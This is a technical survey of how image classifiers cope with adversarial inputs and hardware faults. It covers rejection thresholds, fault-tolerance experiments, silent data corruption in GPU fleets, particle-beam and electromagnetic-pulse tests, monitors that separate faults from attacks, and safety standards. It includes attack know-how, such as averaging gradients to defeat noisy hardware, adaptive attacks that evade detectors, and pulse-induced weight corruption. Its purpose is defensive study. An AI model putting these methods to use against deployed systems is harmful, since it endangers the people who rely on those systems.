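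Two studies each cover half of that experiment. Sotgiu and colleagues plot accuracy under attack against the share of clean images that their system wrongly rejects, for several attack sizes, but they inject no hardware faults. *RACE-AIMC* (2026) describes a threshold for analog chips whose errors vary slightly from one chip to the next. The method measures the average difference between a chip's logits and those of a digital reference, subtracts it, and accepts a label only if the gap between the two highest logits is large enough. It then freezes the threshold and uses fresh examples to calculate an upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers. This limit is guaranteed only if later inputs are statistically similar to the fresh examples. An attacker who chooses the inputs breaks that condition, and a new fault in the chip would also undermine the guarantee.

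### Attacked digits and missing weights

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, apply both attacks and faults to the same network. They trained a small network with three convolutional layers and one output layer on the MNIST digits for ten epochs (passes through the training data). Adversarial training added five epochs on a mix of clean digits and digits altered by a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.3. They also pruned some of the networks by setting the weights closest to zero, between 20% and 80% of the total, to zero and retraining the rest.

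To simulate faults, they set more and more of the remaining weights to zero, in steps of 10%, until 80% were gone. They repeated everything five times. These are the adversarially trained networks' average accuracies, with the standard deviation across runs where faults were present:

| Weights pruned | Clean digits, no faults | PGD attack, no faults | Clean digits, 40% faults | PGD attack, 40% faults |
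|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 91.2% | 70.4% ± 31.1 | 60.5% ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 98.4% | 92.3% | 80.9% ± 13.8 | 71.1% ± 10.6 |
| 40% | 98.3% | 91.3% | 93.6% ± 1.4 | 81.1% ± 4.7 |
| 60% | 98.4% | 92.3% | 89.1% ± 7.0 | 79.0% ± 7.4 |
| 80% | 98.3% | 89.6% | 72.4% ± 17.0 | 54.8% ± 17.8 |

The attack reduced accuracy more in damaged networks, by 10 to 18 points with 40% of the weights missing compared with 6 to 9 points without faults. With 80% missing, every network's accuracy was close to chance.

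Adversarial training also made the networks more fragile. On clean digits, they began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinarily trained networks, and the gap was clear beyond 20% faults. Dangarikar and Merkel hypothesize that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the training examples, and that missing weights let it move back. The extra five epochs of training are another difference between the two kinds of network.

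The large standard deviations make the averages hard to interpret. A single very low run could explain the 70.4% ± 31.1 in the first row, since four runs at 84.3% and one at 14.8% would produce it. With five runs, that average has a standard error of about 14 points, and the apparent advantage of pruning 40% of the weights could be chance. Dangarikar and Merkel treat the results as evidence of the direction of the effects, not their precise size.

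### What zeroed weights leave out

Zeroed weights can occur in real hardware. For example, a processing unit that cannot reach its memory may read a zero in place of each weight. But zeroed weights are a poor substitute for bit flips. Six particular bits would have to flip to turn a floating-point weight of 0.5 into zero. Dangarikar and Merkel's faults also only remove signals, whereas the most destructive bit flips add enormous ones.

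The difference affects rejection. If 40% of the weights in each of the four layers are zero, each layer passes on roughly 60% of its signal, ignoring biases. The logits then shrink to about 0.6⁴, or 13%, of their original size. A gap of 15 between the top two would fall to 1.9, which gives a confidence of at most 0.87. A threshold of 0.9 would reject that answer even if the correct class still ranked first.

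Missing weights should therefore cause many rejections, some of them needless, before they cause many wrong acceptances. At 80% faults, the scores would depend almost entirely on the added constants. The measured accuracies fit this, since several are within a tenth of a percentage point of 11.35%, the accuracy of a network that labels every MNIST test digit "1". Dangarikar and Merkel did not report confidence, so nobody has checked whether a threshold would have rejected those labels.

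### Earlier evidence of a trade-off

Duddu, Pillai and colleagues had already found that adversarial training could make a network less tolerant of faults (*Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, 2019). They compared a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, the variant of adversarial training described earlier, with one trained under Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises large weights. As the share of parameters stuck at zero rose from 50% to 90%, the TRADES network lost 26.93 points of accuracy and the regularised one lost 1.14. These figures exclude any accuracy lost before the fault rate reached 50%.

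Their explanation is that losing a few weights does less harm when a network spreads its computation over many similar weights, as with the clipped weights described earlier. The weights of the TRADES network had a standard deviation of 0.125, compared with 0.032 for the regularised one. A companion study, *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks* (Duddu, Rao and Balas, 2019), supports this explanation. With half the weights in its fully connected layers stuck at zero, a regularised network kept 84.8% accuracy and an unregularised one 54.5%. That study did not test attacks, and its "adversarial" training sets two networks against each other to produce smoother internal features.

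Most of the 2019 comparison uses a weaker measure. Duddu and colleagues estimate fault tolerance from the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on the test data. A network that guesses on all data has no gap, but it is useless with or without faults. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 17.2 points with TRADES and 9.3 with ordinary training. Adversarial training made little difference on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, where the gap for a convolutional network was 8.9 points with TRADES and 8.0 with ordinary training, and the gaps for a simpler network were 8.8 and 8.6.

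The same problem affects their mathematical guarantee. They show that differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide individual training examples, limits the gap to e^ε − 1 + δ, where ε and δ measure how much information may leak. At their strictest setting, ε = 0.49, this allows a gap of 63 points, although the measured gap was 0.75. At their next setting, ε = 2.97, the limit is far above 100 points, so it rules nothing out. Neither limit bounds the damage from a fault.

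*Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) lets an attacker change both the input and the weights, each within a fixed limit. Adversarially trained networks were at least as vulnerable to altered weights as ordinary ones. Protecting a network against altered weights can in turn make it less robust to altered inputs. In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), small changes to the weights during training improved resistance to attacks, but large ones reduced it, apparently because the network used capacity to resist them. The trade-off therefore depends on how strongly a designer trains against each kind of change.

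### Training against faults as if they were attacks

Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, apply the idea behind adversarial training to hardware faults. While training their network, DieHardNet, they corrupt blocks of values in the output of a randomly chosen layer for three quarters of the images, and they increase the size of the errors as training proceeds. The error patterns come from experiments that exposed real chips to radiation.

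They also changed the network's design. DieHardNet caps each activation at 6, applies the cap before the step that rescales each layer's values, and filters out undefined values. To see what each change contributed, they injected faults into the layers' outputs and measured the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Version of the network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-44 | 18.2 | 16.4 |
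| Activations capped at 6 | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| Cap and training with faults | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| Cap applied before rescaling | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Cap before rescaling and training with faults | 5.9 | 7.5 |

The design changes account for most of the improvement, particularly on CIFAR-10. Training with faults, the part of the method borrowed from adversarial training, removed another 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 points on CIFAR-100.

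In a second test, the team corrupted individual instructions on a graphics processor, with 2,000 injections per version. The share of faults that changed the CIFAR-10 label fell from 10.65% in the standard network to 0.10% in DieHardNet. The lower figure represents only two faults, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.4%. On CIFAR-100, the share fell from 10.53% to 1.80%. Faults still altered DieHardNet's CIFAR-10 output in 44% of injections, compared with 46% for the standard network. The scores changed, but the correct label usually still ranked first, and a confidence threshold might have rejected some of those correct answers.

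The gain was smaller under real radiation. In a neutron beam, the standard network's rate of changed labels was 3.5 times DieHardNet's on an older graphics processor. On a newer one, it was 1.2 times DieHardNet's without error-correcting memory and 2.7 times with it. Turning on error correction roughly tripled the standard network's crashes and other visible failures, mostly because the memory stops the program when it detects two flipped bits that it cannot correct.

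DieHardNet does not contradict Dangarikar and Merkel's result, because Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues trained and tested it against faults, without attacking any inputs. They show that the method of adversarial training can be adapted to hardware errors, but they did not test whether a network trained against attacks also withstands faults.

### Memory errors as a defence

Some engineers have proposed using hardware errors to protect a network from attacks. Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, simulated memories that mix six-transistor and eight-transistor cells. At low voltage, the six-transistor cells make errors that the eight-transistor cells avoid, so the mix and the voltage determine how much noise enters the stored activations. The researchers tried different mixes in each layer and kept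 those that gave the highest accuracy under FGSM, a one-step gradient attack.

The noise narrowed the gap between clean and attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but this may only reflect a drop in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one network lost 6.1 points of clean accuracy to the noise, which would narrow the gap by the same amount even if accuracy under attack stayed the same.

More seriously, Bhattacharjee and colleagues left the noise out of the gradient calculation. They generated each adversarial image using a noise-free network, then tested it on a noisy one. They describe the effect of hardware noise as gradient obfuscation, a defence that makes an attack's gradients misleading or useless. Inputs that would fool the network still exist, but the attack has trouble finding them.

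An attacker who can query the noisy network can often get around this by averaging the gradient over many runs. If the noise is independent between runs, averaging 100 of them reduces its effect to a tenth. Noise also does little against an adversarial input the attacker has already found. In the two-class model from the theory section, suppose an attack has moved the log-odds z to −5 and the hardware adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the network still accepts the wrong label 99.7% of the time.

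Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a fairer test on memristive crossbars, the circuits that do the multiplication in memristor chips. They report that the crossbars' imperfections made networks roughly 10% to 20% more robust than software versions. But when the attacker used the hardware model to calculate the perturbations, PGD still cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 67 to 74 points across the perturbation budgets tested, the smallest of which was 2/255. At most 33% of the attacked images can therefore have been classified correctly.

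Networks with deliberately random weights have had similar problems. A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over many plausible sets of weights, and several researchers had claimed this makes it naturally robust. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found mistakes in the experiments behind those claims and broke the networks with fairly simple attacks. They also defeated detectors that flag inputs when the network's uncertainty is high, so rejecting inputs on which noisy copies of a network disagree may not be safe either.

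*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) concludes that randomised classifiers may be safe against an attacker who can make only small changes or has to produce them in real time. The published evidence on memory noise shows that it makes harmful inputs harder for an attacker to find, but does not establish that fewer of them exist. None of these memory experiments included a rejection rule.

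### Adversarial inputs as faults

Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, propose treating a broken neuron as an internal fault and an altered image as an external one. For either kind, they suggest increasing the severity of the fault and checking whether performance declines gradually. They apply this approach to photographs of house numbers, using noise, rotations, distortions and several attacks, with more than one attack budget.

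Instead of accuracy, they measure how much information the predicted label T carries about the true label Y:

I(T; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the true label before seeing the prediction, and H(Y | T) is the uncertainty after. For the house numbers, the maximum is 3.2 bits. A network trained with a penalty on large weights started at 2.50 bits and 90% accuracy, while one trained without the penalty started at 2.75 bits and 94%. The penalized network's curve fell more gradually under attack, which measuring accuracy at a single budget could miss.

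This measure is unsuitable for judging rejection. Suppose an attack makes the network label every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on. Anyone who knows the pattern can recover the true digit, so the label carries maximum information about the digit even though accuracy is zero. Galloway and colleagues observed this under strong attacks and argue that the images had become genuine examples of the new digits. But a weak network could produce the same score after invisible changes to the images, as long as the attack always reached its target. A system that acts on the label would then accept a wrong answer every time.

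Attacks also differ from random faults because an attacker searches for the worst case. The tested networks tolerated random noise far better than any attack. In the theory section's example of a colour image, an attacker could easily shift z by the 6.20 needed for a wrong acceptance. If the same pixel changes had random signs, the chance of a shift that large would be below 10⁻²⁷⁵.

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) analyses susceptibility to attack and the probability of a harmful random perturbation in separate theorems. A classifier's good results under random input noise are almost no evidence that it can withstand an attacker.

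Disastrous bit flips in floating-point weights are easy to find by chance. In VGG16, about one random flip in 80 can cause serious damage, so testers can estimate the probability of a collapse by injecting many random faults. An attack has no such probability, and a test shows only the damage done by the best attack tried so far.

### Telling a fault from an attack

A system that can distinguish attacks from faults can respond to each appropriately. Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, built a monitor to tell them apart. In split computing, a small device runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting activations, called feature maps, to a server that runs the rest. The monitor is a small neural network on the server that classifies each incoming feature map as clean, faulty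 or attacked.

For training and testing, they used a ResNet-50 and 2,500 ImageNet photographs. They injected faults as blocks of flipped bits, a pattern based on how errors spread in graphics processors. Their simulated attacker knew the layers on the device but could only send queries to the server. In the version they recommend, which compresses each feature map to three channels, the monitor sorted the maps as follows:

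| True condition | Sorted as clean | Sorted as faulty | Sorted as attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.58% | 0.00% | 4.42% |
| Faulty | 1.27% | 96.69% | 2.04% |
| Attacked | 2.01% | 0.03% | 97.96% |

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97.84%. The monitor increased the number of operations by 31.07%. If the server rejected every map that the monitor did not classify as clean, it would still wrongly accept about 2% of the successful attacks. For faults, the 1.27% is an upper limit on wrong acceptances, because some faulty maps would have received the right label anyway.

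In normal use, the 4.42% of clean maps misclassified as attacked would matter more. If one map in 1,000 were disturbed, the monitor would raise about 44 false alarms for each real one. A version with nine channels had a false alarm rate of 0.40% and an F1 score of 98.51%, but needed 34.32% extra operations. The 0.40% appears to come from one false alarm among about 250 clean test maps, so the true rate could be above 2%. The nine-channel monitor also missed more attacks, classifying 4.02% of them as clean.

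Faults were easier to recognise than attacks. In the three-channel version, the values in faulty maps had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.70 in clean maps and 0.74 in attacked ones. Esposito and colleagues also removed maps with undefined values from the data, so these would again need a separate check. Their attack followed the gradient that increases the overall size of the feature map and was not designed to evade the monitor. Adaptive attacks evaded nearly all the earlier detectors, so the 97.96% result does not show how well the monitor would work against an attacker who knew about it.

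Distinguishing faults from attacks matters because the wrong response can leave the cause in place. After a fault, the operator should test the device and repair or replace it, since rejecting one image does not help with the next if the hardware is still damaged. After an attack, the hardware is undamaged, and running the same image on another device would probably give the same wrong label. The system should reject the input, rely less on that camera and act more cautiously. A monitor that mistakes a fault for an attack may still prevent the immediate error, but it leaves the damaged device in service.

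Each feature map in the experiment had at most one disturbance, and the monitor must choose a single category. If someone attacks an image on a damaged device, the monitor can report the fault or the attack but not both, so the operator may repair the chip but keep trusting a compromised camera. Separate outputs for faults and attacks would let the monitor report both, but testing them would require feature maps from attacked images on faulty hardware.

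## Physical hardware and deployed systems

An operator who wants to tell a faulty chip from an attacked image has to know what real faults look like. In most experiments so far, researchers chose the faults themselves. Companies that run large data centres have found that real faults often come from defective circuits inside processors, and that the same few chips go wrong repeatedly. These companies' records mostly cover general computing and language model training, and do not include counts of rejected answers.

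### Defective chips in large fleets

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures, which come from ByteDance. A checker that ran during 35 million hours of graphics processor (GPU) time found 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 GPUs, about one per 1.9 million hours. Only three caused a visible failure, such as an undefined training loss. The team could reproduce every incident on the GPU responsible. As engineers removed faulty GPUs, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second.

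A defective chip may still work correctly most of the time. On one faulty GPU, the same small training job ran 50 times with identical settings and went wrong only once. Another GPU passed every test after a reboot, but its fault came back a month later.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs at the same company. Tests before deployment had caught only 25% of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. When the team reran the computation that had exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others about once in 100 million runs. The hardware's error counters did not register the faults.

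The known-input tests described earlier could easily miss faults like these, because a test image puts one fixed set of numbers through the chip and a defect may appear only with certain operations or ranges of values. In Zheng and colleagues' experience, synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. In a trial by Lei and colleagues, the vendor's diagnostic tests caught two of eight faulty machines.

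*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million at Google silently corrupt data. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 hardware platforms. Defective processors produced wrong outputs at a median rate of 820,000 per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. On one widely used platform, testing after installation but before use found 12% of the defective machines, and the rest were found in service.

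Meta (2025) reports a similar frequency, about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by radiation. One of Meta's test programs takes 45 to 60 days to cover the fleet, and another takes days. A defective device could therefore give answers for days or weeks before a test caught it.

If one chip in 1,000 is defective and errs at Google's median rate, the fleet averages about 820 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours. Nearly all of these errors come from the defective chips, which keep producing them, whereas a model of independent random flips would spread the errors evenly over all the chips. A confirmed fault is therefore a reason to distrust the device as well as the answer.

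### From a defective circuit to a wrong label

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in a detailed model of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU by fixing one point in the circuit at 0 or 1 in each run. Of the 600 million corrupted values, 50.7% were zeros, 48.3% were other finite numbers and only 1.0% were infinite or undefined. A check for infinite and undefined values would therefore detect few of the corrupted values, although detecting one is enough to reveal a fault.

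The ordinary corrupted numbers did not look like the result of independent bit flips. Fewer than 40% of them differed from the correct value in only one bit, and exponent bits changed least often. The errors also recurred at regular intervals in memory. Faults in the control logic, which schedules the work, often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one block of processor cores. Lei and colleagues found a regular pattern of errors in groups of four in a real GPU and traced it to a single matrix-multiplication unit.

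Zeros should weaken a network's scores and lead to rejections, as in Dangarikar and Merkel's experiment with missing weights. But Tung and colleagues found so many zeros partly because their output memory was initialized to zero and faulty control logic left it unchanged. A deployed classifier may write its outputs to memory that still holds activations from the previous image. The same fault could then make it repeat the previous answer with normal confidence, and neither a range check nor a confidence threshold would catch the error. No one has published measurements of how often this happens.

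A small-integer format limits the effect of a flipped weight bit in memory, but it cannot correct errors from a defective multiplier. Zheng and colleagues tested matrix multiplication on four defective GPUs. Two gave wrong results with 8-bit integers, while all four gave correct results with two 16-bit floating-point formats.

### Chips in particle beams

Researchers study radiation faults by placing a working chip in a particle beam that delivers many years of natural exposure in a short time. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a beam gives a realistic error rate because it strikes the whole device, but does not show which part failed.

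*Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) compares several programs on a small processor. A classifier for handwritten digits had 3.2 times the average rate of silent corruption, while its rate of detected failures was 54% below average. The classifier was more likely than a typical program to fail without warning. In the study, a silent error counts as critical if it changes the class and tolerable otherwise. Neither category shows whether a confidence threshold would have rejected the answer.

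*Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2026 study, exposed tensor processing units, chips built for neural networks, to neutrons, protons and heavy ions, with a total exposure equivalent to 104 million years on Earth. Faults damaged rectangular regions of a layer's output instead of single bits. A fault injector based on these patterns predicted failure rates within a factor of 1.7 of the beam results on average. Simulations can therefore be realistic if they reproduce measured damage patterns.

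Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues tested six vision transformers on a low-power chip of the same family. Vision transformers are a newer type of image network that processes an image through parallel units called attention heads. Adding heads affected the failure rate far more than making each head larger. The ISIS Neutron and Muon Source, which provided the beam, reports that output errors became more likely as models grew. This fits the simpler explanation given earlier for wide networks, that they have more bits that can flip.

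### Pulses and skipped instructions

Someone with physical access can cause faults with much cheaper equipment. *The Weight of a Bit* stored up to 4 megabytes of a network's weights on a memory chip, fired one electromagnetic pulse from a coil just above it, then read the weights back and ran the damaged network on another computer. At the most sensitive position, a pulse changed about 15% of the bytes, or some 600,000. The changes formed a periodic pattern that stayed the same after power cycles and over several days.

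They tested the networks on 4,096 ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, where guessing gives 0.1% accuracy:

| Network and weight format | Before the pulse | First part damaged | Middle part damaged | Last part damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |
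| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |

Integer weights protected VGG-11 well when the pulse hit the middle of the network, but not when it hit the first layers. The results include only accuracy, so it is unknown whether the damaged networks assigned high confidence to their wrong labels.

A pulse can also disrupt the program. *The Weight of a Bit* describes an earlier experiment in which electromagnetic and laser pulses made a microcontroller skip a single instruction while running an 8-bit network. This changed the prediction, and some errors persisted in later computations. A checksum over the weights would not detect this fault, because skipping an instruction leaves the stored weights intact.

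### What a system can do with a rejection

A vehicle still has to act after its classifier rejects an input. If the classifier rejects a traffic sign, the vehicle may have time to consult another source, but Khokhar and colleagues expect a pedestrian detector's rejection to trigger emergency braking.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h can brake at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs about 14 metres to stop. If the classifier rejects an unclear shape 25 metres ahead, the car must start braking within 0.8 seconds, or 24 images from a camera that takes 30 a second. The rejection is safe if it triggers automatic braking, which can meet this limit, but dangerous if it relies on a driver who needs two seconds to take over.

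A railway system that stops the train after several cycles without output has a built-in safe response, but needless rejections can also trigger it. For example, a system that runs ten cycles a second and stops the train after five rejections in a row would make an unnecessary stop about once every 90 hours if it needlessly rejected 5% of inputs, each independently of the others. Real rejections tend to cluster because fog or glare affects many images in a row, so unnecessary stops could be far more frequent.

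When a classifier on an aircraft rejects an input, the aircraft has to continue without an answer. A second classifier helps only if it accepts some inputs that the first rejects. Khokhar and colleagues propose measuring how often both reject the same input, which they call the double reject. If each classifier rejects 10% of inputs, both reject only 1% when their rejections are independent, but they could both reject as many as 10% if the same images are difficult for both.

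Restarting the hardware may also take too long. According to an Infineon engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *The One Bit Problem That Can Break a System*, a particle strike on a memory chip's control logic may require switching the power off and on, which rules out real-time recovery. The article also describes a recall of Airbus A320 aircraft after solar radiation corrupted flight-control data during flight, though that case did not involve a classifier.

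### Checking aircraft classifiers one answer at a time

Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, propose a way to decide which answers an aircraft system can use. Instead of certifying a whole network, their method certifies individual outputs:

1. The network labels the input.
2. DEM creates 1,000 randomly altered copies of the input, each within a set distance of it.
3. The network labels the copies, and DEM counts how many receive the original label.
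4. If the count exceeds a threshold, DEM certifies the answer. Otherwise, it sends the input to a human expert.

The idea is that random changes rarely alter the label of a genuine image, but often alter the label of an image that an attacker has pushed just across a decision boundary. For each class, Katz and colleagues choose the distance and threshold that maximize a weighted average of the share of genuine inputs certified (weight 0.3) and the share of attacked inputs flagged (weight 0.7).

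They tested DEM on CIFAR-10 photographs. These are some of the results for a ResNet:

| Class | Correctly labelled images certified | Attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Frog | 99% | 99% |
| Ship | 88% | 96% |
| Airplane | 63% | 92% |
| Dog | 56% | 91% |
| Cat | 51% | 91% |

Across all ten classes, DEM sent about 26% of the correctly labelled images for review. A detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality certified more genuine images in most classes but flagged only 30% to 57% of attacked ones. A second version of DEM labels each input as certified, adversarial or unknown, so the expert only has to examine the unknown ones.

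Katz and colleagues removed every clean image that the network misclassified from the test, so the results do not show whether DEM catches ordinary errors. They also used PGD attacks with changes of at most 0.005, about a sixth of the common budget of 8/255, and did not design them to evade DEM. An adaptive attacker could look for an image whose altered copies also receive the wrong label.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the results overall do not meet aerospace certification standards. They cite a limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for the most serious failures. If DEM misses 1% of attacks, as it did for frogs, and every missed attack causes such a failure, the aircraft would meet that limit only if it faced no more than one attack per 10 million hours.

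### What safety standards count

Engineers usually assess protection against hardware faults with IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. It divides failures into safe ones and dangerous ones, and the dangerous ones into detected and undetected. Two of its measures are

diagnostic coverage = detected dangerous failures / all dangerous failures

safe failure fraction = (safe failures + detected dangerous failures) / (safe failures + all dangerous failures)

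Suppose a classifier chip has 1,000 failures per billion hours. 400 are safe, and 600 would produce dangerous wrong labels. If a monitor detects 540 of the dangerous failures, diagnostic coverage is 540/600, or 90%, and the safe failure fraction is (400 + 540)/1,000, or 94%. The monitor misses the other 60, which is six times the target of 10 per billion hours for the strictest level of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles.

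Detected dangerous failures count as favourable in the safe failure fraction because the system is supposed to respond before harm occurs. If the fallback is too slow in 180 of the 540 detected cases, only 360 should count. Diagnostic coverage then falls to 60% and the safe failure fraction to 76%, with 240 dangerous failures left without a timely response. ISO 26262 therefore requires the system to detect a fault and reach a safe state before the fault could lead to a hazard.

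The safe failure fraction can also rise without dangerous failures becoming less frequent. Adding parts with another 1,000 safe failures per billion hours raises it from 94% to 97%, but the rate of dangerous failures stays at 60 per billion hours.

Diagnostic coverage resembles the error drop described earlier, but it counts hardware failures instead of wrong labels. It excludes successful attacks on a healthy chip, so a monitor can have excellent diagnostic coverage and still accept every attacked image. For road vehicles, separate standards cover these other risks: ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by a function's inadequate performance without any hardware fault, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity.

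Scholz, Hauer and colleagues wrote in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* (2022) that the car industry had no suitable standard for assessing the safety of neural networks. Two documents have since narrowed this gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, discusses using AI inside safety functions and using conventional safety functions to supervise AI. It is a technical report and sets no binding requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

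Katz and colleagues report that aviation regulators do not consider DO-178, the usual software guidelines, applicable to neural networks. Researchers had worked on certifying networks for the less critical levels D and C, but none had reached level A, which applies where a failure could kill people.

### When rejections become routine

Operators may learn to ignore or switch off a system that often rejects correct answers. Khokhar and colleagues call a classifier that rejects many correct answers "almost unusable", but offer no evidence from deployed systems. No published study appears to have followed operators working with a rejecting classifier.

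The closest evidence on how operators may respond to frequent rejections comes from hospital alarms. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, warned that staff had become desensitised to medical alarms and sometimes turned them down or off. It cited estimates that 85% to 99% of alarm signals needed no clinical response. A rejection is harder to ignore than an alarm because the classifier also withholds its label, but operators can still bypass the rejector or approve every rejected case without looking.

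Even a useful rejector can create this problem. Scholz and colleagues trained a second network to recognise inputs that the main classifier was likely to handle badly, so that the system could pass them to a verified fallback. One version reduced wrong acceptances from 12.0% to 2.1% on 10,000 pictures of clothing, according to their published counts. It rejected 37% of the pictures, but the main classifier would have labelled 73% of those correctly. The system accepted 95% of trousers but only 11% of coats, so an operator who saw mostly coats would have to review most pictures.

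Designers can have the system confirm a suspected error before it involves a person. ByteDance's checker first runs a test that takes little compute, then repeats a suspicious computation only when the processor has spare time. One of its tests, which looks for unusual values, raised 21 warnings in 35 million GPU-hours. The team traced 11 of them to faulty GPUs, and another six came from one suspicious GPU whose fault the diagnostic tools could not reproduce.

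Running the classifier again on the same image can expose an intermittent hardware fault, because the results will often differ, but it cannot expose an attacked image. Confirming a suspected attack requires independent information, such as data from a second sensor, before the vehicle must act.
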